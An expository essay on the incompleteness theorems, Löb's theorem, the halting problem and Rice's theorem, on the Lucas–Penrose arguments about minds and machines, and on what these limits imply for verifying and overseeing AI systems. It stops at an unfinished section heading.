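# Which limits from incompleteness constrain AI self-verification and oversight

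## What do the incompleteness theorems and their relatives say?

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, are two results in mathematical logic about what a fixed set of axioms and rules can prove. According to the first, any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that covers basic arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical sentence. According to the second, such a set cannot prove its own consistency. Related limits followed: Alfred Tarski's on defining truth (1933), Alan Turing's on predicting whether a program will stop (1936), Henry Gordon Rice's on predicting anything else about what programs compute (1953), and Martin Löb's on what a set of axioms can prove about its own reliability (1955).

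An AI system is a program, and verifying a program means proving something about it. Some writers on AI safety have therefore used these theorems to argue that an AI cannot verify itself, and others to argue that nobody can verify or oversee it. But each theorem rules out something specific under specific hypotheses, and people who overlook either can draw conclusions far from what was proved.

### Theories, consistency and soundness

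In these theorems, a theory is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) gives the checking program in a few lines. The program rejects a supposed proof if any line is neither an axiom nor a consequence of earlier lines, or if the last line is not the sentence to be proved. Otherwise it accepts the proof. A computer can also list every theorem of the theory by generating all strings of symbols in turn, running the checker on each, and keeping the conclusions of those that pass.

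Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. It is too weak to prove that x + y always equals y + x. Peano arithmetic (PA) adds induction, the principle that if something is true of 0, and is true of the next number whenever it is true of a number, then it is true of all numbers. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), usually with the axiom of choice added (ZFC), is far stronger and is enough for practically all ordinary mathematics.

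A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In standard logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, which for arithmetic means true of the natural numbers. Soundness is the stronger condition. For example, the single axiom "any two numbers are equal" gives a consistent theory, because a world with only one object would satisfy it, but the theory is not sound, because the axiom is false of the natural numbers.

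### Claims that something happens, and claims that it never does

Much depends on the form of the sentence to be proved. A Σ1 sentence has the form "there is a number n for which this checkable condition holds". An example is "program p halts", which means there is a number n such that p has stopped after n steps. A Π1 sentence has the form "for every number n, this checkable condition holds". An example is "program p never deletes a file", which means that for every n, p has deleted nothing after n steps.

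A true Σ1 sentence always has a proof, even in Q, because one can run the program until it stops and write down the run. Likewise, a false Π1 sentence always has a refutation, because a single counterexample disproves it. A true Π1 sentence may have no proof, since checking finitely many steps can't show that something never happens. So if a theory contains Q and a Π1 sentence is independent of it (the theory neither proves nor refutes the sentence), the sentence must be true. A consistent theory containing Q also never proves a false Π1 sentence, since it would then prove the refutation too. If such a theory proves that a program never does some particular thing, its consistency is therefore enough to trust the proof.

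### Provability as a formula

Gödel's central step was to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. A formula is a string of symbols, which can be coded as a number, much as a computer stores text. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be coded as a number too. The proof checker then becomes a computable relation between numbers, "n codes a proof of the sentence with code m", and even Q can verify each instance of it. Gödel built this relation in a chain of 46 definitions, the last of which is "provable formula".

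That last definition is the provability predicate. For a theory T, □A is the arithmetical Σ1 sentence "some number codes a proof of A in T". Con(T) is the Π1 sentence ¬□(0 = 1), "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T", which expresses that T is consistent.

The later theorems need □ to meet three derivability conditions:

- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
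- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

Take 1 + 1 = 2 for A and PA for T. PA has a proof of this sentence, the proof has a code n, and PA can carry out the check on n, so PA proves □(1 + 1 = 2). That is D1 at work. D2 records the fact that a proof of A → B and a proof of A, placed end to end with B as a new last line, make a proof of B. D3 is the reasoning behind D1 carried out inside T, and it is the laborious one: *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, puts the work for PA at about a dozen pages. (Some accounts number D2 and D3 the other way round.)

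The list does not include □A → A, "if T proves A, then A". The soundness schema consists of all such sentences, one for each A. It is the closest T can come to expressing its own soundness.

### Gödel's first theorem

The proof needs a sentence that, in effect, refers to itself, and the diagonal lemma gives a general way to construct one. Let P(x) be any property of sentences that arithmetic can express through their codes. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x has property P". Let b be the code of B, and let D be the sentence that results from putting b into B. Since B is the formula with code b, D is the sentence that B(b) describes. So D holds exactly if D has property P, and T can prove this equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns that T proves only that D and "D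 has property P" have the same truth value, which is less than saying that they mean the same.

Choose "not provable in T" for P, and the recipe yields the Gödel sentence G, for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose T proves G. By D1 it proves □G, and by the equivalence it proves ¬□G, so T is inconsistent. Suppose instead that T proves ¬G. Then it proves □G, although no proof of G exists, and so T proves a false Σ1 sentence. Gödel ruled this out with an extra assumption somewhat stronger than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a slightly different sentence for which plain consistency is enough, and the theorem in its modern form has three hypotheses:

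*If T has axioms that a computer can recognise, contains Q (or can translate and prove its axioms), and is consistent, then some arithmetical sentence is independent of T.*

G is a Π1 sentence, so it is true if T is consistent. Anyone with a full specification of T can write G out mechanically.

The theorem needs each of its hypotheses. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so none is left undecided. If a computer did not have to be able to recognise the axioms, one could take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom and have a complete theory, though nobody could use it. Some useful theories contain too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no multiplication, is complete, and a program can decide all its sentences. Tarski showed that the same is true of the elementary theory of the real numbers with both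 addition and multiplication, and with it Euclidean geometry. The theorem does not apply to the theory of the real numbers because that theory has no way to single out the whole numbers among them.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the mirror image of Gödel's sentence: a sentence H for which T proves H ↔ □H. Is H provable? The answer came from Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, a note of four pages. It is yes, and a referee, who turned out to be Henkin, suggested the more general form that now carries Löb's name:

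*Let T have axioms that a computer can recognise and enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma and D1–D3. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

The proof has twelve lines, and T proves every one of them. S is a new sentence that the diagonal lemma supplies.

1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (□S → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 3 by D2.
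5. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 4 by D2 again.
6. □S → □□S, by D3.
7. □S → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, which is the assumption of the theorem.
9. □S → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. S, because line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □S, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ. The assumption is first used at line 8, and the conclusion follows four short steps later. At the referee's suggestion, Löb added that the same pattern produces a paradox in ordinary language, as in the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." If that sentence is true, then what it states holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This reasoning establishes the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Nothing in everyday language blocks the argument. In arithmetic, "provable" replaces "true", and the step from "φ is provable"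 to φ is not automatic, so line 8 needs the assumption that T proves it.

Löb's theorem shows that T proves the conditional "if T proves φ, then φ" only for those sentences φ that it already proves. This holds even though the conditional leaves open whether φ is true or provable. The trouble that a proof-based AI agent has in approving a successor begins with this limit on what T can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

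### Gödel's second theorem

Now let φ be a contradiction, say 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to ¬□(0 = 1), because 0 = 1 is refutable, and ¬□(0 = 1) is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1. Turned round:

*If T has axioms that a computer can recognise, enough arithmetic for D1–D3, and is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).*

Gödel himself argued differently, observing that T can carry out the first half of the argument for his first theorem and so proves Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which it cannot. Gödel only sketched this argument, and Zach, in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, credits David Hilbert and Paul Bernays with the first detailed proof, in 1939.

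The second theorem requires slightly more arithmetic than Q. Unlike the first theorem, it also depends on how one expresses consistency. Rosser used a modified provability predicate, "there is a proof of A, and no proof of not-A with a smaller code". For a consistent theory, it holds of exactly the same sentences as □. Yet T can prove that 0 = 1 does not satisfy it, and in that sense T proves its own "consistency". The theorem applies to Con(T) only if Con(T) uses a predicate that meets the derivability conditions.

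A theory's proof of its own consistency would be worthless as evidence, even if one could have it. *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that an inconsistent theory T proves every sentence, including Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. The unprovability of consistency does defeat Hilbert's hope of proving all mathematics consistent by elementary means, because if ZFC cannot prove Con(ZFC), then no weaker theory can either.

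The theorem also yields a better example of a theory that is consistent but not sound. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory. This theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one and halt, but the program never halts. A consistent theory can thus prove a false Σ1 sentence, even though it cannot prove a false Π1 sentence.

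### What a stronger theory can prove

PA cannot prove Con(PA), but ZF can. In ZF, one can define the set of natural numbers and what it means for an arithmetical sentence to be true of that set. One can then prove that every axiom of PA is true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. Since 0 = 1 is false, it follows that PA does not prove it. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave a proof of Con(PA) that uses weaker assumptions. It relies on induction along an ordering much longer than that of the natural numbers (up to the ordinal called ε₀). Because this form of induction is enough to prove Con(PA), PA cannot prove that it is valid.

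A simpler way to prove Con(T) is always to add it to T as an axiom. The new theory then proves Con(T) in one line. It cannot prove its own consistency, but one can add that as an axiom too, and so on through infinitely many stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misunderstanding that Gödel found truths that nobody can prove. His theorems concern what can be derived in a given theory, and every sentence that one theory cannot decide is a theorem of some other theory.

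The limit still matters. A proof of Con(ZFC) in a theory stronger than ZFC will hardly reassure someone who doubts ZFC, because that person has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger theory. Proving a theory consistent from outside still requires trusting the theory used for the proof.

### Truth, halting and Rice's theorem

Soundness had to be stated as a schema rather than a single sentence because of Tarski's theorem. Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) such that a consistent theory T, with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma, proved True(A) ↔ A for every arithmetical sentence A. Such a formula would satisfy D1–D3, and T would prove True(A) → A for every A. By the argument for Löb's theorem, T would then prove every A and so be inconsistent. Therefore no such formula exists. A richer language can still define truth for a poorer one, as ZF does for arithmetic in the proof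 of Con(PA).

Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program p and input x, whether p eventually halts on x. Suppose some program could. We could then use it to write a program H that halts on input x exactly when program x does not halt on input x. Given its own code as input, H would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction. Running p on x will reveal that it halts if it does, but no method always recognises when a program will run for ever.

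Rice's theorem extends this from halting to behaviour in general:

*Take any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No program decides correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.*

The proof turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting. We can assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, since otherwise we can argue about the opposite property. Let q be a program that has the property. Given a program p and an input x, we write a new program that, on any input, first runs p on x, discards the result, and then does whatever q does. If p halts on x, the new program behaves like q and so has the property. If p doesn't halt on x, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks the property. A decider for the property would therefore determine whether p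 halts on x.

Rice's theorem covers properties such as "never outputs a password". It does not cover "is shorter than a thousand lines", which concerns the program's text, or "halts within a thousand steps", because two programs with the same outputs can take different times. The theorem also applies only to a decider that must accept every program in a general-purpose language as input. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012), a survey of such results across mathematics, includes two examples that show how much decidability can change with the family of questions. No program can decide, for every finite list of 3 × 3 whole-number matrices, whether some product of them is the zero matrix, but a program can decide whether they have only finitely many different products.

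### One sentence, or a whole family of questions

Logicians use "undecidable" in two senses, and people arguing about AI often confuse them. A sentence is undecidable in a given theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it, and "independent" is a clearer word for this. A problem, meaning an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly.

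A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable in Turing's sense, because either a program that prints YES or one that prints NO answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. The same holds for any finite number of such questions. An appendix to *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a paper on quantum physics, explains that ν questions have 2^ν possible answer sheets, each of which a trivial program can print, and one of which is correct. Calling the safety of one particular AI system "undecidable" in Turing's sense therefore misuses the word. The sentence stating that the system is safe might be independent of PA or ZFC, but that is a separate claim that would need its own proof.

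The two notions do connect. Take an undecidable problem and a theory that can state each of its questions and gives no wrong answers to them. If the theory answered every question, one could solve the problem by listing theorems until the answer turned up. So some questions must be independent of the theory, and in fact infinitely many, because a program could handle a finite number as special cases. Poonen adds that one can in principle compute such a question from a description of the theory, so that a different theory will in general have a different blind spot. For ZFC, assuming that it is right about whole numbers, there is a specific polynomial equation that has no whole-number solution although ZFC cannot prove that it has none. (Gregory Chaitin found another source of unprovable Π1 sentences, in statements about how short a program for a given string can be.)

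A decidable problem can contain an independent sentence, so independence does not imply undecidability. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) gives an example. The problem is to decide whether a grid of quantum particles, with a given rule for how neighbours interact, has a state that minimises the energy of every neighbouring pair at once, however large the grid. For particles with a fixed number d of basic states, there is some grid size L(d) such that checking that size alone settles the question for all sizes, so a finite calculation decides every instance. But Shiraishi encodes into the interaction rule a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, so that the grid has the property exactly if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, the grid has the property, but ZFC cannot prove that it does.

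A finite check can exist without yielding a proof. The critical size L(d) exists, but no program computes it for every d, and for the d in question ZFC cannot prove that any particular number is large enough. A correct decision program therefore exists, but ZFC cannot prove which program it is.

### Questions to ask of an application

When someone cites one of these theorems against the verification of an AI, four questions usually show whether it applies.

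- Which theory, or which class of programs, is meant? Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern one theory at a time, with recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic. Turing's and Rice's concern all programs in a general-purpose language. An AI system is not obviously a theory at all, and a person who treats it as one has to say what its axioms are.
- Is the claim about one case or about all cases? That no universal tester exists is compatible with an easy proof about the system on the bench, or about every system built to a restricted design.
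- Does the proof have to come from inside? The second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem stop T from vouching for T. They do not stop another theory from doing so, for anyone prepared to trust it.
- Are resources bounded? The halting problem allows unlimited time and memory. Whether p halts within a million steps is something one finds out by running it for a million steps. A deterministic program that takes no further input and has a fixed amount of memory must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, so its halting is decidable as well, though the number of possible states may be so large that no one could ever carry out the computation.

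## Can people see truths that no machine can prove?

A consistent theory cannot prove its Gödel sentence, yet people who follow Gödel's proof seem to see that the sentence is true. If every machine is in effect a theory, people can apparently do something that no machine can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published this argument, the best-known use of Gödel's theorem against machines, in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If they were right, human overseers would not share the limits that incompleteness places on the AI systems they check. Most logicians think the arguments fail, though they disagree about which step is wrong.

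### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, presents the argument as a game against a mechanist, someone who holds that the mind is a machine. The mechanist moves first and must name one specific machine M as a model of the mind. Lucas then argues as follows.

1. M has finitely many kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so the arithmetical statements that it can produce as true are the theorems of some theory T.
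2. People do arithmetic and are consistent, so if M is an adequate model of the mind, T contains arithmetic and is consistent.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, T does not prove its Gödel sentence G(T), so M cannot produce it.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G(T) is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that M cannot, and M is not an adequate model.
6. The mechanist could have named any machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

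Because the mechanist has to commit to one machine, some obvious repairs fail. The mechanist can add G(T) to M as an axiom, but the new machine has its own Gödel sentence. A rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences also fails, because the rule has a finite description, so the enlarged machine still corresponds to a theory with a Gödel sentence. Turing objected in 1950 that a person beats only one machine at a time, and that some other machine could supply the missing answer. Lucas replies that the mechanist needs a single machine that does everything a mind does, and that a person can beat whichever one the mechanist names.

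Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies to machines directly. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explains that he preferred Gödel's because it also raises the question of truth, which comes up at step 4.

### What a person learns from Gödel's proof

Hilary Putnam published the standard reply to step 4 in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Gödel's proof shows that *if* T is consistent, then G(T) is true. A person who follows the proof learns only this conditional, which T also proves. To conclude that G(T) is true, the person must also know that T is consistent. Torkel Franzén, whose 2005 book collects misuses of the theorem, adds that for theories in general, people have no idea whether the Gödel sentence is true, even when it is.

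*Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers's (1995) review of *Shadows of the Mind*, describes what would follow if some sound theory F captured human reasoning. F would prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but it would prove neither that sentence nor its own consistency. People would therefore be unable to tell whether F is consistent, which would hardly be surprising, since F might be as complicated as a brain.

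To know of every theory whether it is consistent, Lucas's person would have to know of every Π1 sentence whether it is true. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, takes PA and adds as an axiom the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that can be written as a Π1 sentence. If the hypothesis is false, PA refutes it, and the enlarged theory is inconsistent. If it is true, the enlarged theory is consistent, given that PA is sound. Knowing whether this theory was consistent therefore required settling the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could do in 2018. The same construction works with any unsettled Π1 sentence. No program can decide whether each Π1 sentence is true, because it would then solve the halting problem. So anyone who grants people this ability at step 4 has already assumed that people surpass every machine.

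Lucas's picture of a mind that can always improve on a theory has a further difficulty. Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, corrects a claim in *Shadows of the Mind* that a consistent theory always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. Let F be PA with the negation of Con(PA) as an extra axiom. If PA is consistent, so is F, and the Gödel sentence of F is therefore true. But that sentence implies that PA is consistent, which contradicts F's extra axiom, so adding it makes F inconsistent. Someone who wants to improve on a theory by adding its Gödel sentence has to know more than that the theory is consistent.

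Repeating the step indefinitely does not help either. Turing showed in 1939 that if one keeps adding consistency statements to PA, through infinitely many stages and beyond, every true Π1 sentence becomes provable somewhere in the progression. But Feferman notes that no algorithm fixed beforehand can organise all the stages. A person using the progression to find truths has to know which continuations are legitimate, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that people always know this.

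### Whether people know that they are consistent

Lucas can also supply the missing premise through step 2. If M is an adequate model of the mind, then M is consistent because people are consistent. This argument works only if people know that they are consistent.

Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people may be machines, but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, so step 3 fails for it. Lucas answers that human contradictions are more like malfunctions than rules, because people who notice that they have contradicted themselves take something back, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything at all. He also considers a machine that hides its inconsistency, for instance by rejecting the longer of two proofs whenever they conflict. He calls this special pleading, since the machine would apply a rule of inference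 in some cases and not in others only to avoid contradiction.

This shows that people try to be consistent, but not that the principles mathematicians rely on are free of undiscovered contradictions. George Boolos, commenting in 1990 on Penrose's first book, compared users of ZF with Gottlob Frege, who trusted his own system for the foundations of arithmetic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction. Lucas accepts that something similar could happen again, and falls back on informal arguments that people may reasonably assert their own consistency, because thought would otherwise be impossible and because they can resolve to remove any contradiction that appears. But resolving to remove contradictions doesn't prove that there are none, and a programmer could give a machine the same policy.

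Penrose (1996), in a reply to nine commentators on *Shadows*, is less concerned with individual mathematicians, who make mistakes that others can correct. By "human mathematical understanding" he means the ideal standard they use to correct them. He warns that if this standard were unsound, all of science would collapse along with mathematics. The precedent of Russell's contradiction is more reassuring, because mathematicians replaced the faulty axioms and science carried on.

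Chalmers thinks that defenders of AI should not rely on human unsoundness. If human inconsistency were the only flaw in the argument, no sound machine could match people's arithmetical abilities, which he finds implausible. He grants that human reasoning is fundamentally sound, and asks what follows if people cannot tell which theory captures their reasoning.

### A sound algorithm that nobody can recognise as sound

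Penrose argued in 1989, and more carefully in *Shadows*, that mathematicians do not find truths by an algorithm they could know to be sound. This conclusion is weaker than Lucas's. If mathematicians knew that an algorithm was sound, they would know that the corresponding theory was consistent, and therefore that its Gödel sentence was true. The algorithm does not produce that sentence.

Chalmers and Koellner accept this conclusion. It leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose argues that this is implausible, partly because such an algorithm would consist of axioms and rules of inference. He thinks people who relied on these would surely find each of them evident, and could conclude that the whole was sound. Chalmers replies that a program that simulated a brain would not look like this. Logicians can convert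 any such program into axioms and rules that yield the same statements, but a single "rule" might then be about as complicated as the original program, and nobody could see by inspection that it was valid.

People might find out which algorithm they use by studying the brain, but Chalmers points out that they would then be drawing on observations from outside the algorithm. Gödel's theorem prevents F from proving its own consistency with its own resources, but it doesn't prevent a reasoner who has those resources and some extra information from establishing more.

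Penrose's other argument against a hidden algorithm is evolutionary. The algorithm would have to handle questions far beyond what ZF can settle, since people can apply Gödel's procedure to ZF itself. Our remote ancestors had no use for such an ability, so he finds it hard to see how natural selection could have produced the algorithm, or how engineers could. He thinks selection more likely favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he believes no algorithm captures. This is no longer an argument from Gödel's theorem, and Penrose concedes that a hidden algorithm is logically possible.

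### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel had seen this gap before either of them. In a 1951 lecture, he claimed only that either the human mind surpasses every machine, even within pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning no proof humans could ever conceive would settle them. Both could be true.

Let K be the set of all sentences that an idealised human mathematician could prove, and assume that they are all true. Suppose that the theorems of some theory F are exactly the sentences in K. Then F is sound, so by the incompleteness theorems there is a true sentence that F neither proves nor refutes. Since K contains only F's theorems, the idealised mathematician can't prove or refute it either. Gödel added that the undecidable problem can be a Diophantine one, which asks about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations.

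Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not think he could prove either. If some machine did match human mathematics, he said, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. They would mistake this inability to understand themselves for a sign that their minds were inexhaustible.

To find out exactly what follows, Koellner uses a formal theory called EAT. It adds to PA the usual principles about truth and an operator K for "the idealised mathematician can prove". The axioms for K are:

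- K(A) for every logical truth A.
- If K(A → B) and K(A), then K(B).
- If K(A), then A.
- If K(A), then K(K(A)).

These assumptions are generous. Most logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles, so no actual person could read them. Koellner makes generous assumptions on purpose, because the more he grants, the stronger the result if the argument still fails.

EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. It does not prove that the mind surpasses every machine, because William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that one can consistently add to EAT the statement that some machine matches K exactly. EAT does refute the claim that the idealised mathematician *knows*, of some particular machine, that it matches K. Koellner suspects that people have confused "there is no machine that I could know myself to be", which follows from the axioms, with "there is no machine that I am", which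 does not. Paul Benacerraf had already raised the possibility of being a machine without knowing which one in 1967. Lucas and Penrose could still appeal to assumptions that EAT lacks, but Koellner finds none in the arguments discussed so far.

### "I am F"

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose later tried to argue without the premise that people can recognise F as sound. He supposed that F captures human reasoning and asked what a person could conclude from that. "I am F" is shorthand for "F proves exactly what humans can in principle prove", and F′ is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom.

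1. Suppose that I am F.
2. What I can prove is true, so F is sound.
3. "I am F" is true by supposition, so F′ is sound as well.
4. Therefore the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. Steps 1 to 4 establish the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)", which no longer depends on the supposition.
6. I have just proved this conditional, so if I am F, then F proves it too.
7. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts step 4, so I am not F.

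Since F could be any theory, Penrose concludes that no theory matches human reasoning. Putnam's reply does not apply to this argument, which does not require anyone to examine F and find it consistent. Chalmers considers the argument far more challenging than its predecessors. Per Lindström (2001) and Stewart Shapiro (2003) also found it inconclusive in papers devoted to it.

Chalmers finds the problem in step 2, where the person relies on knowing that their own reasoning is sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another commentator on *Shadows*, he shows that a much weaker form of self-trust already leads to contradiction. Let B(A) mean that a reasoner believes A, and let B satisfy the derivability conditions D1–D3 from the previous section, with belief in place of provability. Suppose also that the reasoner firmly asserts "I do not believe a contradiction." The diagonal lemma gives a sentence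 G equivalent to "I do not believe G". The reasoner can work out that if it believed G, it would believe the contradiction B(G) and not-B(G). Since it asserts that it believes no contradiction, it concludes that it does not believe G. This conclusion is equivalent to G, so the reasoner now asserts and believes G, contradicting itself.

This is the second incompleteness theorem with "believes" in place of "proves", and it does not assume that the reasoner is a machine. The same kind of contradiction therefore arises whether or not anyone supposes "I am F", so Penrose is not justified in blaming that supposition.

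Penrose replies that one has to restrict what the reasoner may assert. He imagines an oracle that always correctly announces whether a Π1 sentence is true or false. It can privately believe that all its announcements are correct without contradiction, because that belief is not a Π1 sentence and so is not among the announcements. He says the objection disappears if "sound" in his argument means only "proves no false Π1 sentence".

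The oracle is consistent, but the restriction breaks the argument elsewhere. Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, reconstructs the argument line by line and finds that it needs two principles about human provability: whatever humans can prove is true, and whatever one has proved in the course of the argument is something humans can prove. John Myhill and Richard Montague had shown in the 1960s that no consistent theory with a little arithmetic can contain both principles for every sentence. Limiting them to arithmetical sentences, Π1 or otherwise, avoids the inconsistency, but then steps 3 and 6 no longer follow. If F′ proves an arithmetical sentence A, then F proves "if I am F, then A". That sentence isn't arithmetical, because it mentions what humans can prove, so the restricted principles don't guarantee that it is true. Step 6 has the same problem, because it needs to apply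 the principles to "if I am F, then G(F′)".

Gödel hoped that solving the paradoxes of truth and knowledge would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests this hope with a theory called DTK, in which sentences about truth and provability can apply to themselves. DTK distinguishes determinate sentences, which are true or false, from others such as "this sentence is not true", and it allows the step from "A" to "humans can prove A" only if A is determinate. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is invalid in it, and DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction. Koellner also finds that strengthening the principles about human provability does not change this.

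Two other papers prove stronger results with such theories, but each result has a limitation. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, show that if a theory matched humans on all arithmetical sentences, there would still be some non-arithmetical sentence that humans could know and the theory could not prove. This leaves open the possibility that a machine could match all of human arithmetic, which Lucas and Penrose denied. Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, proves that the mind is not a machine, using a theory of truth known as KF. The proof relies on the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". Any machine that reasons in ordinary logic will prove "the liar sentence holds or it does not", and KF implies that this is not a truth, so the machine's output cannot coincide with the human truths in K. But KF does not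 allow the conclusion itself to count as true either, and a mechanist can fairly blame the theory's handling of the liar sentence.

### What the AI mathematics of 2026 bears on

As of 2026, AI systems find original proofs of research-level results, and proof-checking programs have confirmed some of those proofs line by line. This refutes a more practical conclusion that some people draw from Lucas and Penrose, that computers lack the insight to do original mathematics.

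Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many respects, and claimed only that each machine would have one sentence it could not produce. A computer-checked proof is a theorem of the theory that the checker uses. Gödel's theorem still applies to that theory however many such theorems a system finds, so these proofs neither support nor refute the step from Gödel's theorem to human superiority. Feferman separated the logical question from the empirical one. He found computational models of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that view.

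Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complicated device might come to have a mind of its own and answer the Gödel question correctly. He would not call such a device a machine, because its builders could no longer understand it as the sum of its parts. Taken this way, the argument sets no limit on what engineers can build.

The recent results bear on Penrose's claim that people could hardly set out to build a powerful mathematical algorithm and be unable to see that it is sound. Developers now train systems that do research-level mathematics, and nobody can read axioms and rules off their internal numbers. People trust the resulting proofs because a small, separate program has checked them. This is close to what Chalmers described in 1995. Penrose's algorithm would have to be sound and able to prove everything that humans could ever prove. Today's systems fall short of that, but they weaken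 the suggestion that such algorithms are too strange to exist.

### No exemption for human overseers

Suppose an AI proves, in some theory T, that a program never does a certain harmful thing. The claim is a Π1 sentence, so it is true if T is consistent. To accept it, a human overseer would need a reason to believe that T is consistent, and so would a machine. Gödel's reasoning doesn't provide one for either. If long experience with ZFC is a good reason to trust it, a programmer can add the consistency of ZFC to a machine's axioms for the same reason.

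Corradini and Galvan argue that if a machine's theory proves something humans could never know, then humans could never know that the theory is consistent. Otherwise, they could check the machine's proof and accept the result. They state this for all arithmetical sentences, but it holds only for Π1 sentences, because a consistent theory can prove false sentences of other kinds. For those, humans would have to know that the theory is sound. An overseer who can establish consistency or soundness, as the sentence requires, can therefore come to know what the machine proves, even if the overseer could not have found the proof.

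Even if Lucas and Penrose were right that the mind is not a machine, this would not help overseers. Chalmers's derivation applies to any reasoner whose beliefs satisfy D1–D3, whatever it is made of. A human who met those conditions and claimed to be certain of their own consistency would run into the same contradiction as a program.

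## Can a machine know its own program and its own truthfulness?

Gödel suggested in 1951 that the human mind might be a machine and yet be unable to find out which one. Benacerraf (1967) developed the idea in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reply to Lucas. Logicians later turned it into a theorem about any reasoner that knows about its own knowledge. A program that verified itself completely would know both its own code and that its conclusions are true. According to the theorem, no truthful machine that meets some idealised conditions can know both.

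### Benacerraf's conclusion

Take a machine W, described by its program, and suppose three things:

- I can prove that W's theorems include basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that I can prove everything W can.
- W can in fact prove everything that I can, and whatever follows from it.

Suppose I prove only truths, and a formal system W proves exactly what I can prove. Then W is consistent. Since I can follow this reasoning, I can prove that W is consistent, and so can W. But by Gödel's second theorem, if W proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. W then proves falsehoods, and so do I, which contradicts the assumption that I prove only truths.

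No machine meets all three conditions. Lucas concluded that no machine can prove everything he can. Benacerraf replied that a person might still be the machine W, but with a program too complicated for them to work out, and so be unable to prove that they can do everything W does. In his rejoinder, *Satan stultified*, Lucas (1968) accepted that Gödel's theorem implies nothing about minds without philosophical premises.

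The argument depends on how I am given W. If I can see only W's output, I might watch it forever without learning the program, and without the program I can't write down the sentence Con(W). The difficulty also extends beyond introspection. Even if someone gave me a second copy of myself along with its program, and I could see that it did basic arithmetic, I could not prove that I can prove everything it can.

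### A language for knowledge

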